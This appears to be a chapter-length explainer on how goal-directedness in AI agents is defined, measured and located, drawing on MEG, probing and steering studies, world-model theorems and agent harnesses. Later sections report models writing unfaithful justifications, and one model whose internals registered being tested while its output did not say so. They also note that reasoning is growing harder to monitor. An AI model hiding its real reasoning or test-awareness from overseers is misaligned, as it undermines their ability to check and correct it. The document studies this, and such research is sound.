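The animal experiments suggest a general definition. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This is narrower than the sense of "agent" used so far, and closer to "goal-driven agent".

Their definition is meant to exclude systems that produce a good outcome by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, so an observer who only watched it could describe it as perfectly pursuing the goal of stopping the water. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would not adapt. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

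Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

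and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. The table shows how these chances change if an experimenter moves the cheese or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese on the right only 10 per cent of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mouse ends up where it intended only 25 per cent of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |

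A mouse that chooses right in order to get cheese should switch to the left if the cheese is moved or the ice is altered so that going left now reaches it. Moving the cheese changes the value of reaching each square, as devaluation does, while altering the ice changes where each choice leads. A mouse that had merely learned to turn right would keep doing so after either change.

The mouse also has to know about the change. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese once, even a goal-directed mouse will go to the wrong side. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes made before a system settles on its policy from those made afterwards, because the system can adapt only to the earlier ones. In practice, the experimenter could keep the new arrangement for many rounds so that the mouse can learn it. By recording which changes alter which decisions, their method can identify both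 a system's decisions and the objectives they serve, without assuming either.

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. They treat most systems trained by trial and error the same way. The training process adapts to a changed world, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because its settings are frozen.

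Some systems with frozen settings can still adapt. The assistant that calculates also has fixed code, but it changes its booking when it learns that the strike has made the train unreliable. The observer therefore needs to check whether the finished system can use new information about how the world works when it chooses. An observer who tests only the thermostat or only the trained policy may also miss a goal that shaped it, such as the thermostat designer's goal of keeping the room warm.

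### Scoring a system against a goal

The causal test gives a yes or no answer, but goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's idea to measure the degree. An observer names a goal, uses it to predict the system's choices, and measures how much better these predictions are than random guesses.

The observer first has to decide what the goal predicts. Real agents make mistakes, so a prediction that the system always takes the best action would be too strict. MacDermott and colleagues instead consider every level of success that an agent could have at the goal, from hopeless to perfect. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing about the agent except the goal and how well the agent achieves it. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, because entropy is a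 measure of randomness. For one decision between n actions,

MEG = max E[log π*(a) − log(1/n)]

Here a is the action the system takes, and π*(a) is the probability that a prediction policy π* gave to that action in that situation. 1/n is the probability of that action under random guessing. E is the average over the system's behaviour, and "max" means that the observer uses the prediction policy that does best. If the system makes several decisions, their contributions add up. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

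Suppose a system chooses between two actions and takes the better one 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction policy gives the better action a probability of 0.9 and the other a probability of 0.1. The average logarithm of its predictions is

0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.33

A random guess gives each action a probability of 0.5, and log 0.5 = −0.69. The system therefore scores −0.33 − (−0.69), which is about 0.37 nats when calculated from the unrounded values.

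| How often it takes the better action | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

The score measures evidence that the choices are not random. Ten such decisions at 90 per cent add up to about 3.7 nats, so the observed choices are typically about 40 times as probable under the goal as under random guessing. A system that reliably avoids the better action scores as highly as one that reliably takes it, as the last row shows. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, and they note that one could give such systems a negative score.

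They tried the measure on a simulated agent in a small grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top edge, and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. As they made more of the agent's moves random, its score fell towards zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because many different policies do well at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. The score stayed high when they let the program search for the goal that fitted best, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its path better.

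For any behaviour, there is some goal that fits it perfectly, so searching for the best-fitting goal could bring back the original problem. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over things other than the system's own actions, such as where the agent ends up. If goals could include the actions, every policy without randomness would get the maximum score. They say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore not be very informative.

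The score still depends on what the observer chooses to include. A system that strongly pursues something the observer didn't think to measure may score close to zero, so a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal. The measure also applies only to the situations in which the system acted, and calculating it may become impractical outside small worlds like the grid.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

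MEG gives a low score to an agent that tries hard but isn't very capable. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

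Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 centimetres on average, and the model would reach 17 if it made full use of its ability to measure blocks. If it reaches 16, its goal-directedness score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower its measuring ability allows.

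To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues split each task into smaller ones and tested the model on those separately. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every part equally well there. They used four tasks with three, four or five blocks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest two-block tower. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about 10 per cent, so it needs to average several.
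- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, work out how to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** work out the two towers and build them, although one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant text sometimes appears.
- **Combined:** do all of this without being given the heights.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Several made full use of their abilities when they only had to think about the towers, but most fell short elsewhere, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a perfect score. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably take more measurements, but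 built a poor tower without doing so.

The scores differed from plain ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan them. The models kept roughly the same ranking across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not come close to closing the gap.

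A model that scores low may still be goal-directed, but toward a different goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish quickly, and stopping measurements early serves those goals. The method also assumes that small tasks take less motivation than large ones, and that the models understand how the parts fit together. The researchers found that the models nearly always understood this, though some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. All eight models are now old, and the researchers excluded models trained to reason at length because those models kept inventing the results of their own actions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one can separate effort from ability than of how goal-directed current models are.

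### Is there an objective answer?

Each of these tests depends on the observer's choices. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

In some of the paper's examples, the system can't affect its goal. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching for cheese does no better than one wandering at random, so MEG can't distinguish them and gives a score of zero. It also can't distinguish them if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Zero seems a reasonable score for the grid without cheese if MEG is meant to measure evidence, since the mouse's movements there provide none, but a poor one if MEG is meant to reveal what the mouse wants.

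Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the detail of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. All of these descriptions fit what the mouse did, and an observer can always add more detail. The travelling assistant's choice of the night train likewise fits the goals of arriving by ten, spending less than 100 euros and avoiding aeroplanes.

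But an observer can test many of these descriptions against each other. If the assistant books the 240-euro flight when a strike stops the trains, it was not avoiding aeroplanes or keeping below 100 euros. If the organisers move the meeting to noon and the assistant switches to a later and cheaper train, arriving by ten was not the goal either. Several descriptions will always fit everything the observer has tried. The observer doesn't need to choose between them in those situations, because they make the same predictions, but their predictions may differ in a new situation. Evidence from inside the system might then help the observer choose.

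A measure can be useful even if it depends on a stated goal. MacDermott and colleagues define MEG relative to a goal, much as a physicist states a speed relative to the ground or to a moving train. Two observers who agree on the goal, the possible actions and the situations to include will calculate the same score, and they can check whether the goal keeps predicting the system's choices. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score doesn't identify the system's one true goal, but it may not need to if someone wants to know, for example, whether an assistant will still book a train after the meeting is cancelled.

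Their example of two mice shows a more serious practical problem. If both want the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To score its behaviour, the observer has to model what each mouse believes about the other, including the other's beliefs. This calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A travelling assistant that bargains with a hotel's booking agent raises the same problem. It may turn down a room that suits its owner perfectly because it expects a better offer, and an observer who left the booking agent out of the model would count the refusal as evidence that the assistant wasn't trying to book a suitable room.

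## Where in an agent built on a language model is the action chosen?

An outside observer has to infer how a travel assistant chose the train, but its developers can inspect the language model and the ordinary program around it, called the harness. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans what to do next and the harness turns the model's output into an action, then turns the outcome into new input for the model.

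The model only produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It needs the harness to do anything else, such as read an inbox or buy a ticket.

### One booking, step by step

Suppose the assistant's owner has asked it to get her to her ten o'clock meeting and lets it spend up to 150 euros without asking. At nine in the evening the airline cancels her flight. The night train costs 90 euros and the dawn flight 240. The assistant then works through these steps, and something can still change the outcome at each of them:

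1. The harness checks the inbox, finds the airline's message and starts the model. If it checks only every few hours, the train may be full by then.
2. The harness puts together the model's input: the developer's instructions, the owner's request, descriptions of the available tools, saved notes and the new message. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has nothing else to go on. If the harness leaves out the time of the meeting, the model may settle for a later flight, and if there is no tool for booking trains, it can't book one.
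3. The model writes out its reasoning. It may note that the next flight leaves too late and that the train arrives at eight. On another run it might overlook the train.
4. The model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as the train, the date and the passenger. A wrong date here spoils the journey, however good the reasoning was.
5. The harness checks the call. It can reject it, let it through, or hold it until the owner approves.
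6. The harness sends the booking to the railway's computer. The train may have sold out, or the owner's card may have expired.
7. The harness adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. If the train has sold out, the model may try the dawn flight. That costs more than 150 euros, so the harness asks the owner first.

The loop usually ends when the task is complete. According to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, developers also commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

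In this example, the harness determines which options the model can choose from and which of its choices take effect. Changing the harness can therefore change what an agent does even if the model stays the same. Anthropic describes a coding agent that kept making mistakes with file paths after it had moved to another folder. The developers changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped. They had spent more time improving the agent's tools than its overall instructions.

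Even the model's own selection involves a little ordinary code. At each point the model gives every possible next token a score, z, and a sampling program draws one of them at random with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that only "train" and "flight" are possible as the name of the tool, with scores of 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the program picks the train 88 per cent of the time. At 0.7 it does so 95 per cent of the time, and close to zero it practically always does. The same assistant with the same information could therefore book the flight on one run in eight.

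In practice, the scores may favour one action far more strongly by this stage. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found that once their model had finished reasoning, the probability of the action it was about to name was close to 1. That probability was a poor measure of how uncertain the model had been, so they ran the model repeatedly and counted how often it took each action. If runs end in different actions even though the last step is nearly certain, they must have diverged earlier, while the model was writing its reasoning.

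### Workflows and agents

Developers decide how much of this process to leave to the model. Anthropic calls a system a workflow if code written in advance determines the order of the steps, and an agent if the model directs them. A workflow can still use a language model many times.

If the travelling assistant were built as a workflow, its code might handle every message from an airline with the same fixed steps. The code uses the model to judge whether the message announces a cancellation. If it does, the code looks up every train and flight that arrives before the meeting, has the model rank them, and sends the top three to the traveller. The model's judgements affect the result, since a bad ranking could leave the train out of those three. But the model can't decide to ring the hotel, or to check for a strike before it ranks the trains, because the code has no step for either.

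As an agent, the same model gets the tools and the goal. It could look up trains first, read about a strike, search for buses, and ask the traveller whether she could join by video. Nobody wrote that sequence beforehand. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems, where developers can't predict the number of steps. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where consistency matters more. It also advises developers to start with the simplest design that works, which may be a single call to a model.

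Leaving more steps to the model can let errors build up. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being right and nothing corrects mistakes, a twenty-step task comes out right only 67 per cent of the time. An agent can do better if it detects its mistakes, which is why Anthropic wants agents to check their progress against results from the environment at every step.

The boundary between the two designs is less sharp than the definitions suggest. In one of Anthropic's workflows, a central model breaks a task into parts and hands them to other models. The code requires the task to be split, but the model decides what the parts are. It seems more useful to ask whether the code or the model makes each decision than to ask which label fits the whole system.

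### A model finds its way across a grid

When the model directs a step, the choice might happen anywhere in its many layers. Arghal and colleagues looked for where this happens in GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, using a much simpler navigation task. They gave the model a text map of a square grid and asked it to reach a goal by moving up, down, left or right, one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open floors to mazes.

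On average, 97 per cent of the model's moves were the best available on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but in the full mazes only 67 per cent of its moves were right. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a bias towards one direction or one kind of layout.

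Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In a third kind of grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same grid without a key.

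Nobody had asked the model to collect keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys help players progress, and that the goal in its instructions did not always override this association. If so, the association influenced the model's choice even though it came from training and appeared nowhere in the harness, the tools or the request.

Next they examined the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces for every token. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from those numbers, such as what occupies a given square. The best probe classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It usually located the goal and the agent to within two steps, but it often got the walls wrong.

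This blurred map helps to explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered. The model may have been choosing moves towards the goal but using an inaccurate map. Some of this agreement could be chance, though, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once from its activations just before and just after reasoning. The decoder got the first move right 42 per cent of the time using the activations from before reasoning and 66 per cent using those from after, against 25 per cent for a random guess. For sequences of five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions. With them, the decoder got the first five moves right 7 per cent of the time, against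 about 0.1 per cent for random guesses. Random guessing is easy to beat here, because a route often continues in a straight line and a decoder could learn to expect that.

The probe's accuracy in reading the map also fell, from 75 to 60 per cent, after the model had reasoned. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning shifts the network from representing the surroundings and a rough route towards representing the next move. If so, the model already has a tentative plan before it writes anything, and it works out the particular action while it writes.

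But the researchers could not confirm that the model used the information they had decoded. They replaced activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different position. Doing this in a single layer, at the places where the probes had worked, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model processed the map or just before it output its move.

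### Reading a plan and changing it

A probe that reads a plan from a network may have found something that the network computes but never uses. If researchers alter the plan and the network's behaviour changes to match, they have much better evidence that the network acts on it. Similarly, a thermometer on the wall shows the temperature of the room, but pushing its needle up won't turn the heating off, while warming the thermostat's sensor will. Both instruments carry the same information, so an observer can find out which one controls the heating only by interfering with them.

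Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a test on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Sokoban suits the study of planning because a box pushed into a corner stays there, so one careless move can make the puzzle impossible. The network learned by trial and error and had no built-in world model or planning program. In the terms used for Brooks's and Maes's robots, it looks like a reactive agent with learned links.

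Bush and colleagues set a demanding standard for planning. The network had to form possible sequences of actions, evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and act on the result. They investigated it in three steps:

1. They trained probes to predict two things about each square from the network's activations: from which direction the player would next step onto it, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than others that saw only the board.
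2. They drew these predictions on the board as arrows. The arrows joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a short route that would not work for a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network extra time to compute, the arrows matched its later behaviour better.
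3. They altered the plan. In specially designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, they added numbers to the activations that stood for "never step here" along the short route and for a step onto the long one.

The network normally took the short route. The table shows how often it solved the puzzle by the long route after the researchers altered each of its three layers. As a control, they added numbers of a similar size from untrained probes.

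| Altered layer | Player's route, real probes | Player's route, untrained probes | Box's route, real probes | Box's route, untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The control results varied a lot from one untrained probe to another, so the gap for boxes in the first layer is weaker evidence than the rest. But overall, the network did what the altered plan specified. This is strong evidence that a network can compare possible futures even if its designers never built in that ability. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

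Language models can also prepare for a word long before they write it, and choose the words in between to lead up to it. Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second. They had expected the model to look for a rhyme only near the end of the second line. When they suppressed the activity, the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted a different word, such as "green", the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of 25 poems, often changing the earlier words to fit.

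Not every model does this. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They then ran each model on two poems with different rhymes and copied activations at the line break from one run into the other. In Gemma-3-27B, the ending switched to the other poem's rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In the other models the ending almost never switched, even where probes could predict the rhyme. Those models kept using the last word of the first line as they wrote.

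Only one of the three large models plans at the line break, and five small components in two of its layers carry most of the information there. A reader who relied on the probes alone would have concluded that all three models plan at that point.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses an even stricter definition of planning, in which a representation must cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, and the researchers found that removing its representation of "accountant" could change that "an". In rhyming poems, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large models seldom planned far ahead. *What's the plan?*, a 2026 study, reports that researchers can steer the rhyme, or the answer to a question, across many models. The two results are compatible, because researchers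 may be able to steer a model's ending even if the model hasn't prepared the words that lead up to it.

A couplet is also much shorter than a plan for a journey, so evidence that a model prepares a rhyme eight words ahead doesn't show that it represents the taxi, the train and the hotel before it makes its first tool call.

### Does a capable agent need a world model?

Experiments of this kind examine one network at a time. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that any agent that reaches a wide enough range of goals contains a model of its world. This result challenges Brooks's view that a robot can use the world as its own model and do without an internal one.

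The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, and that the agent can observe its state completely. The agent always has at least two actions, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach this square, then that one", or a choice between such sequences. The agent's policy has no randomness, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best that any agent could achieve.

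Under these assumptions, someone who can only give the agent goals and watch what it does can work out how the environment behaves. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. For example, the mouse on the icy floor ends up where it intended 75 per cent of the time, and the experimenter tells it to choose between two goals. If it starts by going left, it must then try the same slippery step 100 times and succeed at most 60 times. If it starts by going right, it must succeed more than 60 times. A competent mouse goes right, because it is likely to succeed about 75 times. When the experimenter raises the number from 60 to 90, it goes left. By finding the number at which the mouse switches, the experimenter learns that the step works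 about 75 per cent of the time, without looking inside the mouse or testing the ice.

The table shows the largest possible error in the estimate when the true probability is 0.75.

| Subgoals the agent can handle in a row | At least 90% as successful as the best agent | At least 50% as successful |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The length of the goals matters more than the rate of success. Even an agent that fails half the time must have an accurate model of its world if it can pursue very long sequences of goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for an agent that only pursues goals it must reach at the next step. Nobody can recover anything about the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

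Some of these assumptions don't hold in real environments. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, and in the travelling assistant's world, nobody can return to nine o'clock once the train has left. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions by extending the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For agents that choose partly at random, the estimate is less accurate, and the proof requires them to be more than half as successful as the best agent. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on simulated agents that failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error.

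Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right action for every situation and goal would also satisfy the theorem, so an experimenter could extract a world model from it, even though the table compares nothing while it runs. Like Schoppers's universal plans, it would contain the results of somebody's planning. The theorem therefore shows what information a capable agent must contain, but to find out whether the agent uses that information when it chooses, researchers still have to interfere with the agent, as Bush and colleagues did.

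Brooks's robots each pursued only a few goals, so they are not counterexamples to the theorem. A language model that handles thousands of different requests is much closer to the kind of agent the theorem describes.

### Is the choice in the written reasoning?

Most people who want to know why the travel assistant booked the train will read its reasoning. They might read that the train arrives two hours before the meeting and costs less than the flight. These sentences would fully explain the booking if the model made its choice by writing them.

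There is some evidence that the model's written reasoning helps determine the action. In the grid experiment, the next move was much easier to decode after the model had reasoned than before, and by then the model was almost certain to name one particular move. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can use what it has written about the train when it writes the tool call. If a comparison is too long for the network to carry out in a single pass, the model may only be able to make it by writing down the intermediate results.

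But a model can also write reasons for an answer that it already favours. *What's the plan?* discusses earlier experiments in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers, for instance by suggesting one. The models frequently wrote explanations that justified the wrong answer, and later research found the same in newer models trained to reason at length. For a model to write such a justification, the suggested answer must already be influencing it before it starts reasoning. If an advertisement in the traveller's inbox biased the assistant towards one airline, the assistant might give only legroom as its reason.

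A model's account of its own method can be wrong even when nothing has biased it. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one. It had learned to add and to explain addition separately, and nothing in its training forced the two to match.

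An experimenter can test the written reasoning in the same way as a plan inside the network, by changing it and letting the model continue. Suppose the assistant has written that the train arrives at eight, and the experimenter changes "eight" to "eleven". If the model now looks for another way to travel, that sentence was helping to determine the booking. If it books the train anyway, the choice depended on something else, perhaps the timetable that is still in its input. The result may well differ between tasks, so a few tests on flight bookings would be weak evidence about hotel bookings.

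How much a model depends on its written reasoning is also changing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning internally, someone reading the text will miss more of it.

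Researchers have therefore begun to translate the model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a set of activations in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies more when the reconstruction is closer to the original. When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

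The training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but such descriptions may not be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main examples with other methods. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods for monitoring a model's activations directly, because its outputs and written reasoning may reveal fewer problems than they used to.

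## Does knowing an agent's goals make it predictable?

Most people who use an assistant can't inspect its activations, so they have to predict its behavior as they would a colleague's, from what it is trying to do and what it knows. Newell thought this often works, and he explained why in the paper where he proposed the principle of rationality, by which an agent selects actions it knows will serve its goals.

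### Predicting from a distance

An observer can predict what an agent will do without knowing how it works. Much of the agent's knowledge is about its surroundings, which the observer can also see. The agent's goals are internal, but they are fairly stable, and the observer can infer them from its behaviour or, if the agent is a person, ask. The observer then works out what they would do with those goals in that situation and predicts that the agent will do the same. Newell called this "distal prediction". It uses the observer's own reasoning in place of a theory of the agent's reasoning.

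The method predicts some things better than others. As Young and West (2018) point out in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, if we know that someone knows an answer, we can predict that they can give it. We can't predict how long they will take to recall it, because that depends on how their memory works.

A strong chess player's results are much easier to predict than their moves. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99 per cent of the points, so a spectator who knows only the ratings can be almost sure who will win. But a player often has thirty or more legal moves mid-game, and a spectator who is a weak player can't tell which one the stronger player will choose. A spectator who could always predict the move could play just as well. The win is predictable because the stronger player can find a good reply to almost anything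 the opponent does.

Newell used chess to show why an observer can't list everything an agent might know. A position contains only a few pieces, but any number of facts about it could matter to a player who wants to win, such as whether the queen can take a pawn, and whether it still could if the bishop moved. The observer estimates what the player knows by analyzing the position. A player who notices more than the observer will choose moves for reasons the observer has missed.

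Similarly, the traveller may be confident that her assistant will get her to the meeting even if she doesn't know how. That is enough if she cares only about arriving, but not if she would object to some of the ways it might get her there, such as cancelling a colleague's booking to free a seat.

### The lady and the tiger

Newell also argued that describing an agent by its goals and knowledge leaves whole ranges of its behaviour undetermined, which he called "radical incompleteness". His example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king makes his daughter's lover choose between two identical doors, one hiding a tiger that will kill him and the other a lady he will marry. The princess finds out which is which, and learns that the lady is her chief rival in beauty. She nods towards one of the doors and her lover opens it without hesitating, but the story ends without revealing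 what is behind it.

In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a princess signals to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger that will kill him, and behind the other is her rival, whom he will have to marry. The princess wants him to live, but she doesn't want her rival to have him. Each door serves only one of these goals, and nothing she knows settles which matters more. An observer who knew everything she knew and wanted still couldn't say which door she chose. To predict her choice, the observer would also need to know about the mental processes that resolved the conflict.

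An observer who knew how much the princess valued each outcome could predict her choice. If her lover's marriage to the rival is worth 40 to her and his death 30, she sends him to the lady. But she has never faced such a choice before, so the observer has little evidence for these numbers except the choice itself. Newell's objection to relying on such preferences was that a complete list of them, covering every situation, specifies the choices directly instead of deriving them from goals and knowledge.

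The travelling assistant faces a milder version of this problem when the night train is full and the flight costs more than its 100-euro limit. An engineer who has set the weight of each goal can predict whether the assistant will buy the flight, but the owner can't, because the owner knows both goals but not their weights.

### Many agents, or many rules

A group of agents may be unpredictable even if each one is easy to predict alone. Jennings considered this a drawback of building software from agents. Agents decide while they are running which of their goals require dealing with others, whom to approach, and when. An agent that receives a request may carry it out, refuse it or negotiate, so nobody can tell at the start how the exchange will end. Agents acting side by side can also produce emergent behaviour, a pattern that an observer can't explain by studying the agents one at a time.

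Suppose an airline cancels a flight with 150 passengers, each with an assistant like the traveller's, and the night train has 40 free beds. Only 40 assistants can book the train, but an observer who considers each assistant separately will predict 150 bookings. Which assistants get the beds may depend on how often each harness checks the inbox. The other 110 will find the train full and turn to the dawn flight, but its price rises as the seats fill, so the best option for the slowest assistants may be to book nothing.

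According to Jennings, designers can make such a system more predictable by using rules of interaction they can analyse mathematically, fixing the organisation in advance, or limiting how the agents deal with one another. For example, the railway could collect requests for an hour and allocate the beds by lottery. But these restrictions remove some of the flexibility that made agents attractive.

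A reactive agent can be hard to predict even though anyone can read its rules, because rules can have surprising effects in combination. Brooks's robot Herbert, for example, took cans from people's hands although nobody had programmed it to. Or suppose two hotels set their prices by rule. Every morning the first sets its price 2 per cent below the second's, and then the second sets its own 10 per cent above the first's. Each rule looks sensible alone, but together they multiply the second hotel's price by 0.98 × 1.10 = 1.078 every day, so a 100-euro room there will cost about 950 euros in thirty days.

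Someone could predict this price exactly by working through both rules on paper, but would get it badly wrong by reasoning only that hotels want to fill their rooms. If a goal-driven agent set the price, reasoning from its goal would work better than trying to work through rules. An observer who knew the goal could be fairly sure that the agent wouldn't ask 950 euros for a room nobody will take, but couldn't say exactly what it would ask.

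### What a record of behaviour leaves open

An observer often has to infer a trained agent's beliefs from a record of its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved how much such a record reveals about the agent's choices under new conditions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

The assumptions favour an observer trying to predict the agent. The agent has a world model and always takes the action that the model rates best. In the setting where the agent was trained, the model correctly predicts the results of every decision. The observer knows the agent's utility and has unlimited data from that setting, but doesn't know what the world model predicts in other settings.

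Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In the original setting, A works for 40 per cent of patients and B for 60 per cent. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives all of them good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match the record perfectly but make different predictions for these new patients.

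| Patients | Success of A | Success of B | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either world model | 40% | 60% | B |
| New patients, first world model | 20% | 80% | B |
| New patients, second world model | 80% | 40% | A |

In the record, two in five patients had good blood pressure without the drug. Among them, B always worked and A worked half the time. This doesn't make B a safe prediction, because these patients may differ from the rest in other ways, such as fitness. The record doesn't show how the other three-fifths would respond to each treatment if a drug corrected their blood pressure, and the two models differ on this.

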